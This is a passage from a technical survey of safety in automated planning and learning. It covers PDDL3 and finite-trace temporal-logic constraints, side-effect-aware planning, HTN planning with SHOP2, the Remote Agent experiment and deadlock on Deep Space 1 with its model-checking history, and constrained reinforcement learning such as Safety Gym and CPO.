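This constraint is weaker than dont-disturb. An agent could copy the file to tape, erase the tape and then delete the file, because the constraint only requires that the file was on tape at some earlier time. Requiring the file to always be on disk or tape would rule that out. But if that requirement covers every possible file name, a single name with no file on either at the start violates it, and no plan is valid. Dont-disturb exempts such names.

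Constraints in PDDL3 can also be soft, which means that a plan may break them at a price that the user sets. Gerevini and Long point out how hard it is to use prices to put a constraint strictly above, say, fuel consumption, because the price must exceed any possible fuel bill and nobody may know how large that bill can get. For a constraint *C* that should outrank speed, they suggest minimising

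(1 if the plan violates *C*, otherwise 0) + (1 − 1/total time).

If the plan takes at least one unit of time, the second term is at least 0 and less than 1, so saving time can never compensate for a violation. Weld and Etzioni's fixed order gives the same priority without this arithmetic.

Many planners cannot handle these operators directly, so researchers translate them into ordinary preconditions. One method in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) computes what must be true before each action for φ to be true afterwards. This is the regression of φ through the action, which Weld and Etzioni's planner also uses for evasion. For "paper.tex is on disk or on tape" to be true after the command `rm paper.tex`, paper.tex must already be on tape. The translation adds this as a precondition of the command, so any planner that respects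 the new precondition makes the backup first.

To handle sometime-before, the translation adds a fact to the state that records whether the file has ever been on tape. It blocks any action that would delete the file while this fact is false. If an always or sometime-before constraint is already violated at the start, the translation marks the problem as unsolvable, because no later action can undo the violation.

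Earlier translators had to write out every action for every combination of objects. An action that picks up two of 500 blocks at a time would need 249,500 copies. Mantenoglou and colleagues avoid unnecessary copying and prove their translations correct. On domains from the latest planning competition, their translated problems were orders of magnitude shorter than those produced by translators that copy everything, and a leading planner performed competitively on them.

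The new preconditions block an action only if it breaks a constraint immediately. An action may lead to a permitted state from which every path to the goal breaks the constraint, and a planner can waste much of its search there. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, developed methods that learn during the search which states necessarily lead to a forbidden condition. These methods often did better than translation or discarding only the states where the condition already holds. Computing shields from temporal logic for systems that learn involves a related calculation.

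### Turning a formula into an automaton

PDDL3's operators are fixed patterns. Linear temporal logic allows arbitrary combinations, but its standard version describes infinite runs, whereas a plan ends. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) applies the same formulas to finite sequences. There, □φ means that φ holds through the last state, and ◇φ means that φ holds at some point up to and including the last state. On an infinite run, □◇φ means that φ keeps recurring and ◇□φ means that φ eventually holds for good, but on a finite sequence both mean only that φ holds in the last state.

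Let *d* mean that paper.tex has been deleted and *t* that it is on tape. The sometime-before constraint then becomes

□¬*d* ∨ (¬*d* U (*t* ∧ ¬*d*)),

where U means "until". Either nobody ever deletes the file, or it stays undeleted until a moment when it is on tape and still on disk. Every formula of this logic has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the sequence one step at a time. Here three states are enough.

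| Current state of the automaton | Reads: not deleted, not on tape | Reads: not deleted, on tape | Reads: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup yet (start) | No backup yet | Backed up | Violated |
| Backed up | Backed up | Backed up | Backed up |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

A plan satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in one of its accepting states, "No backup yet" or "Backed up". A plan that breaks the safety requirement puts the automaton in "Violated", a sink from which no continuation reaches an accepting state. If the designer adds the goal "disk use falls below 90% at some point", the automaton also has non-accepting states for plans that have not yet met the goal but still can.

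A planner that adds the automaton's current state to the planning state no longer has to look back through the history. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) uses such automata as monitors in robot planning, where the software must choose both a sequence of tasks and the movements that carry them out. The automaton for a long formula can be very large. De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, found that the construction is exponentially more efficient for formulas that refer only to the past. "Whenever the file is gone, it was on tape before" is naturally written this way. But the designer has to write it that way from the beginning, because converting formulas to or from this form takes a lot of computation.

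Researchers have also used finite-trace logic to relax the assumptions that Weld and Etzioni most wanted to drop. In *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), the environment reacts to each of the agent's actions, and the next state depends on both the action and the reaction. *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (2026) combines the same kind of automaton with a version of the Markov decision process, for robots whose actions have uncertain results. Neither change helps with harms that the formula omits.

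### Side effects on other agents

A dont-disturb constraint protects only what someone thought to list. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, tried to reduce harm without such a list. They define a side effect as any change a plan makes that is not part of the goal. The simplest remedy is to choose a plan that reaches the goal while changing the fewest other facts. But this treats all facts alike, so deleting paper.tex counts as one change, the same as deleting a worthless temporary file.

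Klassen and colleagues therefore also measure harm by what other agents can still do afterwards. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards. It has a policy side effect if the other agent's existing way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if some other way does. For a list *H* of goals *g* and agents *i*, with a weight *w* for each pair, the score of a plan π is

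Σ *w*(*g*, *i*) × [1 if agent *i* cannot reach *g* after π, otherwise 0].

In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot enter those squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. With all weights at 1, the direct route scores 3 because oil blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a plan that includes cleaning scores 1 because only the wood remains out of reach. The beaver can then reach the tree, and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a different path.

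To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues turn side effects into penalties. Once the truck has reached its goal, the translated problem stores a copy of the state. Each of the other agents then tries to reach its own goal from that state, which is restored between attempts. The planner can mark a goal as checked without penalty if the agent reaches it, or skip the goal and add its weight to the plan's total penalty. In the plan with the lowest total, the truck's actions, which come first, block the other agents as little as possible.

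The tests covered 12 small problems, each with two to four goals that other agents might have. The table shows how many of those goals each kind of plan blocked in four of the problems.

| Problem | Ordinary plan | Plan with fewest changed facts | Plan with fewest blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Floor tiles (a) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor tiles (c) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage (c) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

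Two enlarged copies of the storage problem gave the same counts, and in the other six problems no plan blocked anything. In the first floor-tile problem, the plan with the fewest changes did more harm to other agents than the ordinary plan, which supports measuring harm by its effect on those agents. The experiments are too small to show how often this happens. Ordinary plans took about half a second each to compute, while plans that blocked the fewest goals took 14 to 97 seconds.

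Like restore, this method ranks below the goal in Weld and Etzioni's order of priority. The truck reaches the factory even though the beaver loses the wood, and it would still go if every route blocked all three animal goals. The method also replaces the list of things to protect with a list of goals others might have. It doesn't protect goals missing from that list, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot could disrupt those goals further while preserving the listed ones. They also assume that other agents act only after the robot has finished, and they consider only the next goal someone might pursue, not a series.

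Finally, the model must include the facts needed to represent side effects. A planner cannot avoid breaking a vase if its model does not distinguish a broken vase from an intact one. People usually write planning models by hand for one task and leave out most unrelated facts. Klassen and colleagues expect this to change if planners start using more general models learned from data, which could represent many more side effects but could also be inaccurate. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) argues that incomplete goals may then become an important problem for symbolic planners too.

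## The SHOP2 planner and the Deep Space 1 spacecraft: objectives given as procedures

A STRIPS planner may combine its actions in any order that their preconditions allow. Weld and Etzioni's softbot has the same freedom except where a constraint restricts it. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the designer writes procedures for each job, and the planner may return only action sequences that follow from them. *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2003) describes a planner of this kind from the University of Maryland. In 1999, NASA had tried another mixture of goals, rules and procedures in Remote Agent, a program that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft.

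### Tasks and methods

An HTN problem consists of an initial state and a set of tasks to carry out, with no goal condition. A primitive task corresponds to one operator, much like a STRIPS operator. For a compound task, the planner needs a method, which specifies the task, a precondition and the subtasks that together count as doing it. Those subtasks may themselves be compound. Nau and colleagues compare methods to the standard operating procedures people follow at work.

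Their introductory example has four methods for delivering packages by truck.

| Task | Precondition | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| transport-two(*p*, *q*) | *p* and *q* are packages | transport(*p*) and transport(*q*), in no fixed order |
| transport(*p*) | *p* is at *x* and has destination *y*; truck *t* is available | dispatch(*t*, *x*), load(*t*, *p*), move(*t*, *x*, *y*), return(*t*, *y*) |
| dispatch(*t*, *x*) | none | reserve(*t*), move(*t*, home, *x*) |
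| return(*t*, *y*) | none | move(*t*, *y*, home), free(*t*) |

Load, move, reserve and free are primitive. Reserving a truck deletes the fact that it is available, and freeing it adds the fact again.

SHOP2 plans the steps in the order in which the trucks will carry them out, so it can track the state of its model at every point. It repeatedly picks a task that doesn't have to wait for any other. If the task is primitive, SHOP2 checks the operator's preconditions, updates the state and adds the action to the plan. If the task is compound, SHOP2 chooses a method whose precondition holds and replaces the task with the method's subtasks. If no operator or method applies, it goes back to an earlier choice and tries another. The plan is complete when no tasks remain.

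Once SHOP2 chooses a method, it must also plan as far as that method's first action before it works on any other task. The method's precondition must hold in the state just before that action, and steps from another task could make it false.

### Delivering two packages

Package p1 is at l1 and must go to l3. Package p2 is at l2 and must go to l4. Trucks t1 and t2 are at home and available. The task is transport-two(p1, p2).

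| Task that SHOP2 takes up | Result |
|---|---|
| transport-two(p1, p2) | Two tasks remain, transport(p1) and transport(p2) |
| transport(p1) | SHOP2 chooses t1 and puts the four subtasks in place of the task |
| dispatch(t1, l1) | This becomes reserve(t1) and move(t1, home, l1) |
| reserve(t1) | The action enters the plan, and t1 is no longer available |
| transport(p2) | Only t2 is available, so SHOP2 has to choose it |
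| dispatch(t2, l2) | This becomes reserve(t2) and move(t2, home, l2) |

If SHOP2 had been free to take up transport(p2) before reserving t1, it could have assigned the same truck to both packages. The finished plan has six actions for each truck:

| Truck t1 | Truck t2 |
|---|---|
| reserve(t1) | reserve(t2) |
| move(t1, home, l1) | move(t2, home, l2) |
| load(t1, p1) | load(t2, p2) |
| move(t1, l1, l3) | move(t2, l2, l4) |
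| move(t1, l3, home) | move(t2, l4, home) |
| free(t1) | free(t2) |

The two columns may interleave in any way. SHOP2 may also swap the trucks, or finish one delivery and then send the same truck out again. If each method's steps run in the order listed, there are 1,852 possible plans, and in every one a truck leaves home, fetches one package, drives to the package's destination and comes back.

### What the methods rule out

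Given the same operators, plus one for unloading, and the goal that p1 be at l3 and p2 at l4, a STRIPS planner could send one truck from home to l1, l2, l3, l4 and home again, which takes five moves instead of six. Nothing forbids this shared trip in SHOP2, but SHOP2 cannot return it because no method leads to it: a truck on its way to one package isn't available for another. The goal also allows plans with any number of detours and plans that leave the truck at l4, but the methods don't.

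A designer can therefore prove some properties just by reading the methods. One such property is that a truck moves only while it is reserved. Every move in the table comes after reserve(*t*) and before free(*t*) within the same delivery, and no second delivery can take the truck in between, so the property holds in every plan that SHOP2 can return, however it searches. Similarly, the robot in the four rooms stayed out of B because the designer had removed the moves that lead there.

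Such proofs get harder when tasks have no fixed order, because SHOP2 may put steps from one task between the steps of another. A condition that a method checks before its first step may no longer hold by its third. The designer can protect the condition with a flag, as "available" protects the truck here, or mark a step `:immediate`, which makes SHOP2 plan it directly after the previous step.

The designers of TLPlan and TALPlanner, two planners from the same period, instead wrote rules in temporal logic that describe bad states, and the planners could explore everything else. Nau and colleagues found it hard to say which kind of advice guides a search better. The difference matters for safety, because TLPlan may return a harmful plan if its designer forgets a rule, whereas SHOP2 may miss a useful plan if its designer forgets a method. SHOP2 can still return a harmful plan if a method is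 badly written.

### The 2002 competition

Fourteen systems entered the 2002 International Planning Competition, and SHOP2 won one of the top four awards. It solved 899 of the 904 problems it attempted, more than any other entrant. TLPlan solved 894, and TALPlanner, which could not handle problems with numbers, solved 610. Even TALPlanner solved several hundred more than the fully automated planners, which received only the operators. SHOP2 was usually slower than TLPlan and TALPlanner, and none of the three consistently found the best plans.

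These results reflect both the designers' knowledge and the search. Nau and colleagues put much effort into the methods for each type of problem. In one type, ZenoTravel, planes carry passengers between cities and can either "fly" or "zoom", which is faster but burns more fuel. To save fuel, the designer can write methods that always choose "fly" and send the nearest plane. When the researchers let SHOP2 search on its own for the best plan, without a time limit, it finished only the very smallest problems before they stopped waiting.

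Relying on human knowledge also introduced mistakes. At the previous competition, in 2000, the team wrote every domain description by hand for SHOP2's predecessor, SHOP, and got two of them wrong. SHOP returned incorrect plans, and the judges disqualified it from those two domains. Its search procedure has a proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the domain description is right. For SHOP2, the team wrote a program to translate PDDL operators, then added the methods by hand.

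The extra work can be worthwhile where people already think in procedures. Nau and colleagues found it fairly easy to describe one large transport problem, UM-Translog-2, with methods, but they took several months to work out how to write it in PDDL for the other competitors. *Applications of SHOP and SHOP2* (Nau, Kuter and colleagues, 2004) reports that the two planners had users in government, industry and universities.

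### Requirements that no STRIPS goal can express

Methods can express requirements that a condition on the final state cannot. Suppose an alarm test consists of ringing a bell exactly twice. The single method test → ring, ring specifies this. In STRIPS, performing an action twice in a row leaves the same state as performing it once, because the second time it deletes and adds the same conditions. Any goal that holds after "ring, ring" therefore already holds after "ring". The designer could get around this by defining two actions, ring-first and ring-second, but that changes the operators rather than the goal.

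A harder requirement defeats this repair too. A robot may put any number of identical balls into a bag, one at a time, and must then take out exactly as many. Two methods for the task "play" describe this:

play → put, take

play → put, play, take

Applying the second method twice and then the first gives three puts followed by three takes. Suppose a STRIPS model has *k* conditions and therefore at most 2ᵏ states. If the robot puts in 2ᵏ balls, the model passes through 2ᵏ + 1 states, counting the first, so at least two must be the same. Suppose these occur after *i* balls and after *j* balls, with *i* < *j*. The model then allows the same sequences of actions from both points. If *i* takes lead to the goal after *i* puts, they also lead to it after *j* puts, with balls still in the bag. No fixed set of conditions avoids this, although a model with a numerical counter does.

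Classical and HTN planning can be compared in general by treating each action as a letter and each plan as a word, so that the plans for a problem form a language. In classical planning this language is always regular, meaning that a machine with finitely many states can recognise it. Höller and colleagues showed in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* (2014) that the plans for an HTN problem always form a context-sensitive language. Context-sensitive languages are a much larger class than regular ones. If every method fixes the order of its subtasks, the language is context-free, like the language of the balls.

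This expressive power makes planning harder. Erol, Hendler and Nau proved in 1994 that no algorithm can decide, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists. Their proof uses the similarity between methods and the rules of a context-free grammar, which replace a symbol with a sequence. They encode two grammars as two sets of methods and give the planner one task from each, in no fixed order. Preconditions make the steps of the two tasks alternate, so that each letter from the first must match the next letter from the second. A plan exists exactly when the grammars have a word in common, which no algorithm can decide in general.

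Nau and colleagues note that the result holds even if tasks and conditions have no arguments. The problem becomes decidable for a finite set of conditions if the designer fixes the order of all tasks and subtasks, as SHOP required. Checking a finished plan is easier than finding one. Because the language is context-sensitive, an algorithm can always decide whether a given sequence of actions follows from the methods.

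### When no method fits

Suppose truck t1 is available but already parked at l1, next to the package. The only method for dispatching a truck begins with a move from home, and t1 isn't at home, so SHOP2 fails even though the truck could be loaded where it is. The written route through D failed the same way in the four-room example. The failure isn't dangerous, but the package won't be delivered until somebody writes another method.

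Some HTN planners can fill such gaps by inserting actions that no method calls for. Here a planner could first drive t1 home and then follow the usual procedure, which is clumsy but works. Geier and Bercher proved in 2011 that insertion also makes it decidable whether a plan exists. Roughly, the planner no longer needs a method to call itself repeatedly, because it can insert whatever actions the repetition would have supplied.

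The methods no longer provide most of their guarantees. They still determine what a plan must contain, but not what else it may contain. In the example, the truck moved without a reservation. Similarly, a test that should ring the bell exactly twice may ring it three times. To keep a prohibition in force, the designer has to state it separately, for instance by making the reservation a precondition of every move.

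A language model can also supply a missing procedure. When no method applies to a task, *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) asks ChatGPT how to break the task down, then checks the proposal against the effects the designer declared for that task. Any plan it returns provably achieves the given tasks, however unreliable the language model is. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for Integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) extends the system to turn successful proposals into general methods and store them for later problems.

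The proof covers what the plan achieves, but it does not show that a person would have approved of how it does so, because the language model may combine the operators in ways no designer considered. Once the system stores such a method, it is in the same list as the methods people wrote. A designer who relied on that list to exclude shared trips or unreserved trucks would have to read each new method or write the exclusions as constraints.

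### When every step succeeds and the purpose fails

The delivery methods mistakenly omit a step to unload the package, so in the plan each truck fetches its package, drives to the destination and returns with the package still on board. The mistake does no harm in a short illustration, but SHOP2 would not reject the plan because of it, since completing a task in SHOP2 means only carrying out a method's subtasks. A planner with the goal "p1 is at l3" would have rejected the plan.

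Agent programming has the same problem. Many platforms for building agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which an agent stores beliefs about the world and commits itself to plans. To react quickly, these platforms usually treat a goal as an event that triggers a ready-made plan. In 2002, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, proposed storing the purpose next to the plans, in the form

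Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*),

which means "achieve condition *s* using the set of plans *P*, and fail if *f* becomes true". Both *s* and *f* are conditions on the agent's beliefs, and they cannot hold together.

If *s* or *f* already holds, the agent does nothing. Otherwise it picks a plan from *P* whose own condition holds and starts carrying it out. It stops as soon as *s* or *f* becomes true, even mid-plan. If the plan succeeds or fails while both are still false, the agent tries again.

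Winikoff and colleagues illustrate this with a hungry cat that sees food on a table and plans to jump onto a chair and then onto the table.

| What happens | Agent with plans only | Agent with Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the chair | The plan fails, and the goal may go with it | Looks for another route, along a shelf |
| There turns out to be food on the shelf | Carries on to the table | Stops and eats |
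| Someone moves the food off the table | Reaches the empty table and counts this as success | Keeps looking |
| No food is left anywhere | May go on with its plan | Gives up, because *f* is true |

An agent needs the condition *s* to check whether it has achieved its purpose, whether the purpose has become impossible, or whether two purposes interfere. Without the plans *P*, it has to work out what to do from scratch while the world changes, and it may adopt a goal it cannot achieve, such as making the rain stop. Like SHOP2's methods, the plans also limit the agent to procedures from the list, however often it tries again.

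This definition leaves three problems for the designer. If neither *s* nor *f* ever becomes true, the agent never stops trying. Because *s* is a condition on beliefs, a cat that mistakes a plastic fish for food will report success. Stopping early can also leave cleanup undone. If a truck's goal is "p1 is at l3", the agent abandons the rest of the plan as soon as someone unloads the package, leaving the truck at l3 and still reserved. The return trip needs its own goal, much as Weld and Etzioni's planner needed separate goals for cleaning up.

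Storing the purpose also lets an agent look for conflicts before it acts. Winikoff and colleagues collect the subgoals that must occur whichever plan the agent chooses, and those that might occur. The agent can pursue two goals at once if none of their possible subgoals conflict, but has to choose between them if any of the unavoidable ones do. Comparing subgoals one at a time can miss a resource shortage. For example, an agent with 50 units of energy can pursue a goal that needs 20 alongside either of two subgoals that need 25 each, but not alongside both.

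### Goals, flight rules and procedures on Deep Space 1

Spacecraft traditionally receive long lists of commands, each scheduled for a set time. Engineers may express their requirements as flight rules, but they use these only to check a list that people have already written. Remote Agent, which NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed, could take goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the main flight experiment needed only two goals: the spacecraft was to spend an hour every day determining its orbit, and to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

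A planner on board turned these goals into a schedule of tasks. To determine its orbit, the spacecraft has to photograph certain asteroids. It therefore has to point its camera at them, which may require a turn. The planner added each of these tasks because its model required them. The model contained the flight rules as constraints between intervals of time. For an interval in which the ion engine produces thrust, for example, it required that:

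- the engine be in standby immediately before and immediately after;
- the spacecraft point steadily in the required direction throughout;
- 2,416 watts of power be available for the engine.

A schedule was legal only if every interval satisfied its constraints. The planner therefore built plans using the same rules that engineers would otherwise have used to check them. It took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each plan for the DS1 cruise.

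A second program, the Executive, carried out the schedule. It was the part of Remote Agent most like SHOP2, because it broke each task down into smaller steps by following procedures that developers had written, with alternatives in case one failed. Unlike SHOP2, it did this during execution, so it could respond to what had just happened. It also maintained the conditions a task required. If a device had to stay on for an hour and went off after ten minutes, the Executive sent the commands to turn it on again. A third program, Livingstone, compared the sensor readings with a model of the hardware, worked out which part had probably failed and suggested repairs.

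Small faults did not affect the schedule as long as the repair fitted into the time allowed for the task. If no repair worked, the Executive discarded the rest of the schedule, put the spacecraft in standby and requested a new schedule from the planner that took the fault into account. If Remote Agent itself malfunctioned, a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection could disable it entirely.

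The developers found the planner's model of the spacecraft hard to get right. Of 580 problem reports during two years of work, 233 concerned the planner. About 45% of these required changes to the model, and fewer than 10% required changes to the search engine that used it. Different parts of a model sometimes relied on different unstated assumptions, so even a small change needed laborious testing.

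Late in the project, the team found that the planner could run out of time if it had to make a new schedule at certain times. A two-day experiment has 172,800 seconds, and a fault could require a new schedule at any of them. The team worked out 25 moments at which the form of the schedule would change and tested 88 starting times at or around them. From the results, they estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of all possible times, and they prepared a procedure for handling such a failure.

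### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999, shortly after 11 a.m. California time. The planner soon alarmed its developers by backtracking far more than it had in a rehearsal the day before. They later found that the spacecraft had a different file of target asteroids from the one on the ground, so the planner had correctly solved a problem that nobody had tested. The planner also handled a simulated fault, a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, by making a new schedule that left the camera on.

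At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to stop. Two concurrent threads in the Executive were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce, so the rest of the schedule did not run. The spacecraft did not appear to be in danger. The team used the Executive's low-level commands to collect information and then ended the run, with about 70% of the objectives achieved.

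Remote Agent stopped issuing commands, although the schedule was sound and it had issued no command that the planner's rules forbade. In the four rooms, a robot that halts in A violates no safety property and disturbs nobody, but a spacecraft whose control program halts while the engine is running keeps accelerating, so here safety depended on the next step being carried out. The planner's model could not represent this failure because it described the engine, the camera and the power supply but not the threads of the program that would carry out the plan.

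By Tuesday evening the team had found the cause and written a correction. The mission's managers decided not to send it, because there had been too little time to test it and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. Instead they accepted a new six-hour experiment, which the team designed and tested overnight. It ran on Friday. This time a message about the state of the ion engine failed to reach Remote Agent, which left it with incorrect information about the engine. The error was harmless, and the experiment met the remaining objectives. In *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, Rayman (1999) told the public that the test had accomplished 100% of what NASA had planned. The figure is correct, but it counts capabilities demonstrated over two runs and is weak evidence of how often such a system would fail on a long mission.

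### What model checking had found two years earlier

A different group at Ames had already found an error of the same kind. In April and May 1997, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used SPIN, a model checker, to examine part of the Executive (*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*). A model checker explores every order in which the steps of several processes can occur, and if one order violates a stated property, it prints the steps that lead to the violation.

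SPIN could not read the Executive's code, which was in the language Lisp. The group therefore wrote a simplified model by hand, about 500 lines for 3,000 lines of Lisp, with only a few tasks. This took some 12 person-weeks, and the checking about one more. They tested two properties. One was that a task gives up all its locks, which reserve parts of the spacecraft's state for it, before it ends. The other was

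□(property broken → ◇ tasks informed).

In words, whenever a condition that some tasks rely on stops holding, those tasks eventually hear of it.

The group found five errors, three of which violated the second property. One of the three lay in a monitoring process that sleeps until something changes. Before going to sleep, the process checks a counter to see whether anything has happened in the meantime:

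1. The monitor reads the counter, finds no change and decides to sleep.
2. Before it does so, another process reports a change and increases the counter.
3. The monitor goes to sleep, having missed the report.

The broken condition now goes unnoticed. The group suggested using a critical section, a stretch of code that no other process can interrupt, for both the check and the call that puts the monitor to sleep, so that no report could arrive between them. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors.

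The code behind the 1999 deadlock also lacked a critical section. The same pattern had survived in another part of the program, outside the model that SPIN had examined. The deadlock never appeared in more than 300 hours of whole-system testing on the ground, because it occurred only if the two threads reached the critical point in the wrong order. Testing more schedules or more spacecraft faults would have done little to produce that order, whereas a model checker tries unlikely orders as well as likely ones.

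After the flight, Havelund and colleagues tried to find the deadlock without contacting the team that was debugging it. They read the code, picked out a suspicious section, rewrote it in Java and ran a new tool, Java PathFinder, which automatically translated the Java into SPIN's language. The tool found the error quickly. But people still had to choose the right code to check, and no one had proved that the 1997 simplifications preserved every error, so a clean result would not have shown that the Executive was free of deadlocks. Bernard and colleagues nevertheless concluded that future teams should formally verify the reasoning engines. The engines stay the same between missions, so several missions can share the cost of verifying them, whereas each new spacecraft needs a new model.

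## Safety Gym, 2019: learning within a budget for harm

Unlike the planners described so far, a reinforcement learning agent usually starts without a model of what each action does. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each step, and gradually changes its policy to make actions with good results more likely. It may have to take a harmful action to find out that the action is harmful. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first the arm may flail at random and hit someone nearby. Researchers mostly train such agents in simulation, where a collision hurts nobody. But Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind Safety Gym, expected training to move into the real world for tasks that are hard to simulate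 well, such as working with people. They proposed giving the agent a limit on harm, separate from its reward.

### A limit on expected cost

The formal model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Besides a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), each action has a cost *c*(*s*, *a*), such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the policy π that maximises

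*R*(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] subject to *C*(π) = E[Σ γᵗ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *d*.

E is the average over all runs the policy can produce, weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and *d* is the budget.

If there are finitely many states and actions and the designer knows the transition probabilities, a linear programme finds the best policy. Its unknowns are the state-action frequencies *x*(*s*, *a*), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*:

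maximise Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*)

subject to Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *c*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *d*, *x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0 and, for every state *s*′,

Σₐ *x*(*s*′, *a*) = μ(*s*′) + γ Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*).

The last line requires the agent to act in each state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there, where μ(*s*′) is the probability of starting in *s*′. The policy then chooses actions in each state in proportion to their frequencies there.

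Suppose a delivery robot makes one choice per trip. Driving fast earns a reward of 10 and causes one collision, driving slowly earns 4 and causes none, and the budget is 0.1 collisions per trip. If *x*(fast) and *x*(slow) are the frequencies of each choice, the programme reduces to maximising 10*x*(fast) + 4*x*(slow), where the frequencies add up to 1 and *x*(fast) is at most 0.1. The best policy drives fast one time in ten and earns an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 per trip, compared with 4 for always driving slowly. It causes about 100 collisions in 1,000 trips by design, and it meets the specification because its average collision rate equals the budget.

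If a fast trip earned 100 instead of 10, this robot would still drive fast only one time in ten, because the budget would not change. In the four-room example, by contrast, a large enough reward for delivery made the robot enter room B despite the penalty.

The solution also has to randomise, because no policy that always makes the same choice earns more than 4 within the budget. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages and under a condition on the model, an optimal policy with *K* cost limits needs to randomise in at most *K* states.

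### Adjusting the price of a collision

A robot that learns from camera images or laser distances has far too many states for this linear programme, and nobody has given it the transition probabilities. Lagrangian methods instead put a price λ on each unit of cost and adjust it during training:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average reward and cost.
2. Change the policy so as to increase reward − λ × cost.
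3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(*C*(π) − *d*)), where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises if the cost is over budget and falls if it is under.
4. Repeat.

In the delivery example, let λ start at 0 and let η be 1. Driving fast is worth 10 − λ and driving slowly is worth 4. Suppose the robot always chooses the option worth more at the current λ, and drives slowly when the two are equal.

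| Trips | Price λ | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Rises from 0 to 5.4 | Fast |
| 8–11 | Falls from 6.3 to 6.0 | Slow |
| 12 | 5.9 | Fast |
| 13–21 | Falls from 6.8 to 6.0 | Slow |
| 22 | 5.9 | Fast |

From trip 12 on, the robot drives fast one time in ten, which matches the linear programme's solution. But it had already collided seven times in its first seven trips, for which the budget was 0.7 collisions.

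A fixed penalty would not have worked either, because the robot always drives fast at 5.9 and always drives slowly at 6.1. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports similar sensitivity in a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for running in a circle and penalized for leaving a safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot spent far too much time outside the safe area, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn reward. According to OpenAI, the advantage of constrained learning is that people choose the outcome, such as an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm works out the trade-off.

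Achiam and colleagues point out that when the penalty weight λ is learned in this way, only the policy at convergence is sure to meet the limit. Starting with a very high λ does not always solve this. In the simplest environments, an initial λ of 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but could substantially reduce the reward. λ may also have fallen again by the time the agent discovers a new and more dangerous way of earning reward. The four-legged robot roughly met its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates, and then its cost rose sharply, faster than λ could increase.

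### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep the cost near the limit after every update, by working out the price afresh each time. An update has these steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect a sample of its behaviour.
2. Estimate from the sample how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost.
3. Among policies close to the current one, find the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit. "Close" means that the average difference in action probabilities, measured by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most δ.
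4. If no nearby policy meets the limit, take a step that only lowers the cost.
5. Check the result against the sample and shorten the step until the estimates satisfy the constraints.

Staying close matters because the sample comes from the old policy and says little about a very different one. If step 3 finds a solution and the estimates are exact, the new policy satisfies

*C*(π_new) ≤ *d* + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

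Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, that the new policy's choice of a single action can cause. Under the formula, a policy can still exceed the budget, but only by a limited amount. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the allowance above *d* is 1,400ε. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound gives no information once ε passes about 0.07.

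Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that keeps every policy within the limit if the initial policy is within it, but its steps would be too small to be practical. In their experiments, CPO stayed near the limit throughout training, while the method with a learned penalty weight often over- or under-corrected. In most of these experiments, they added a safety margin by also counting a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state toward the limit.

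### Three claims about harm

A developer who reports that an agent "satisfies its safety constraint" may mean any of three things.

| Claim | Methods that aim at it | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
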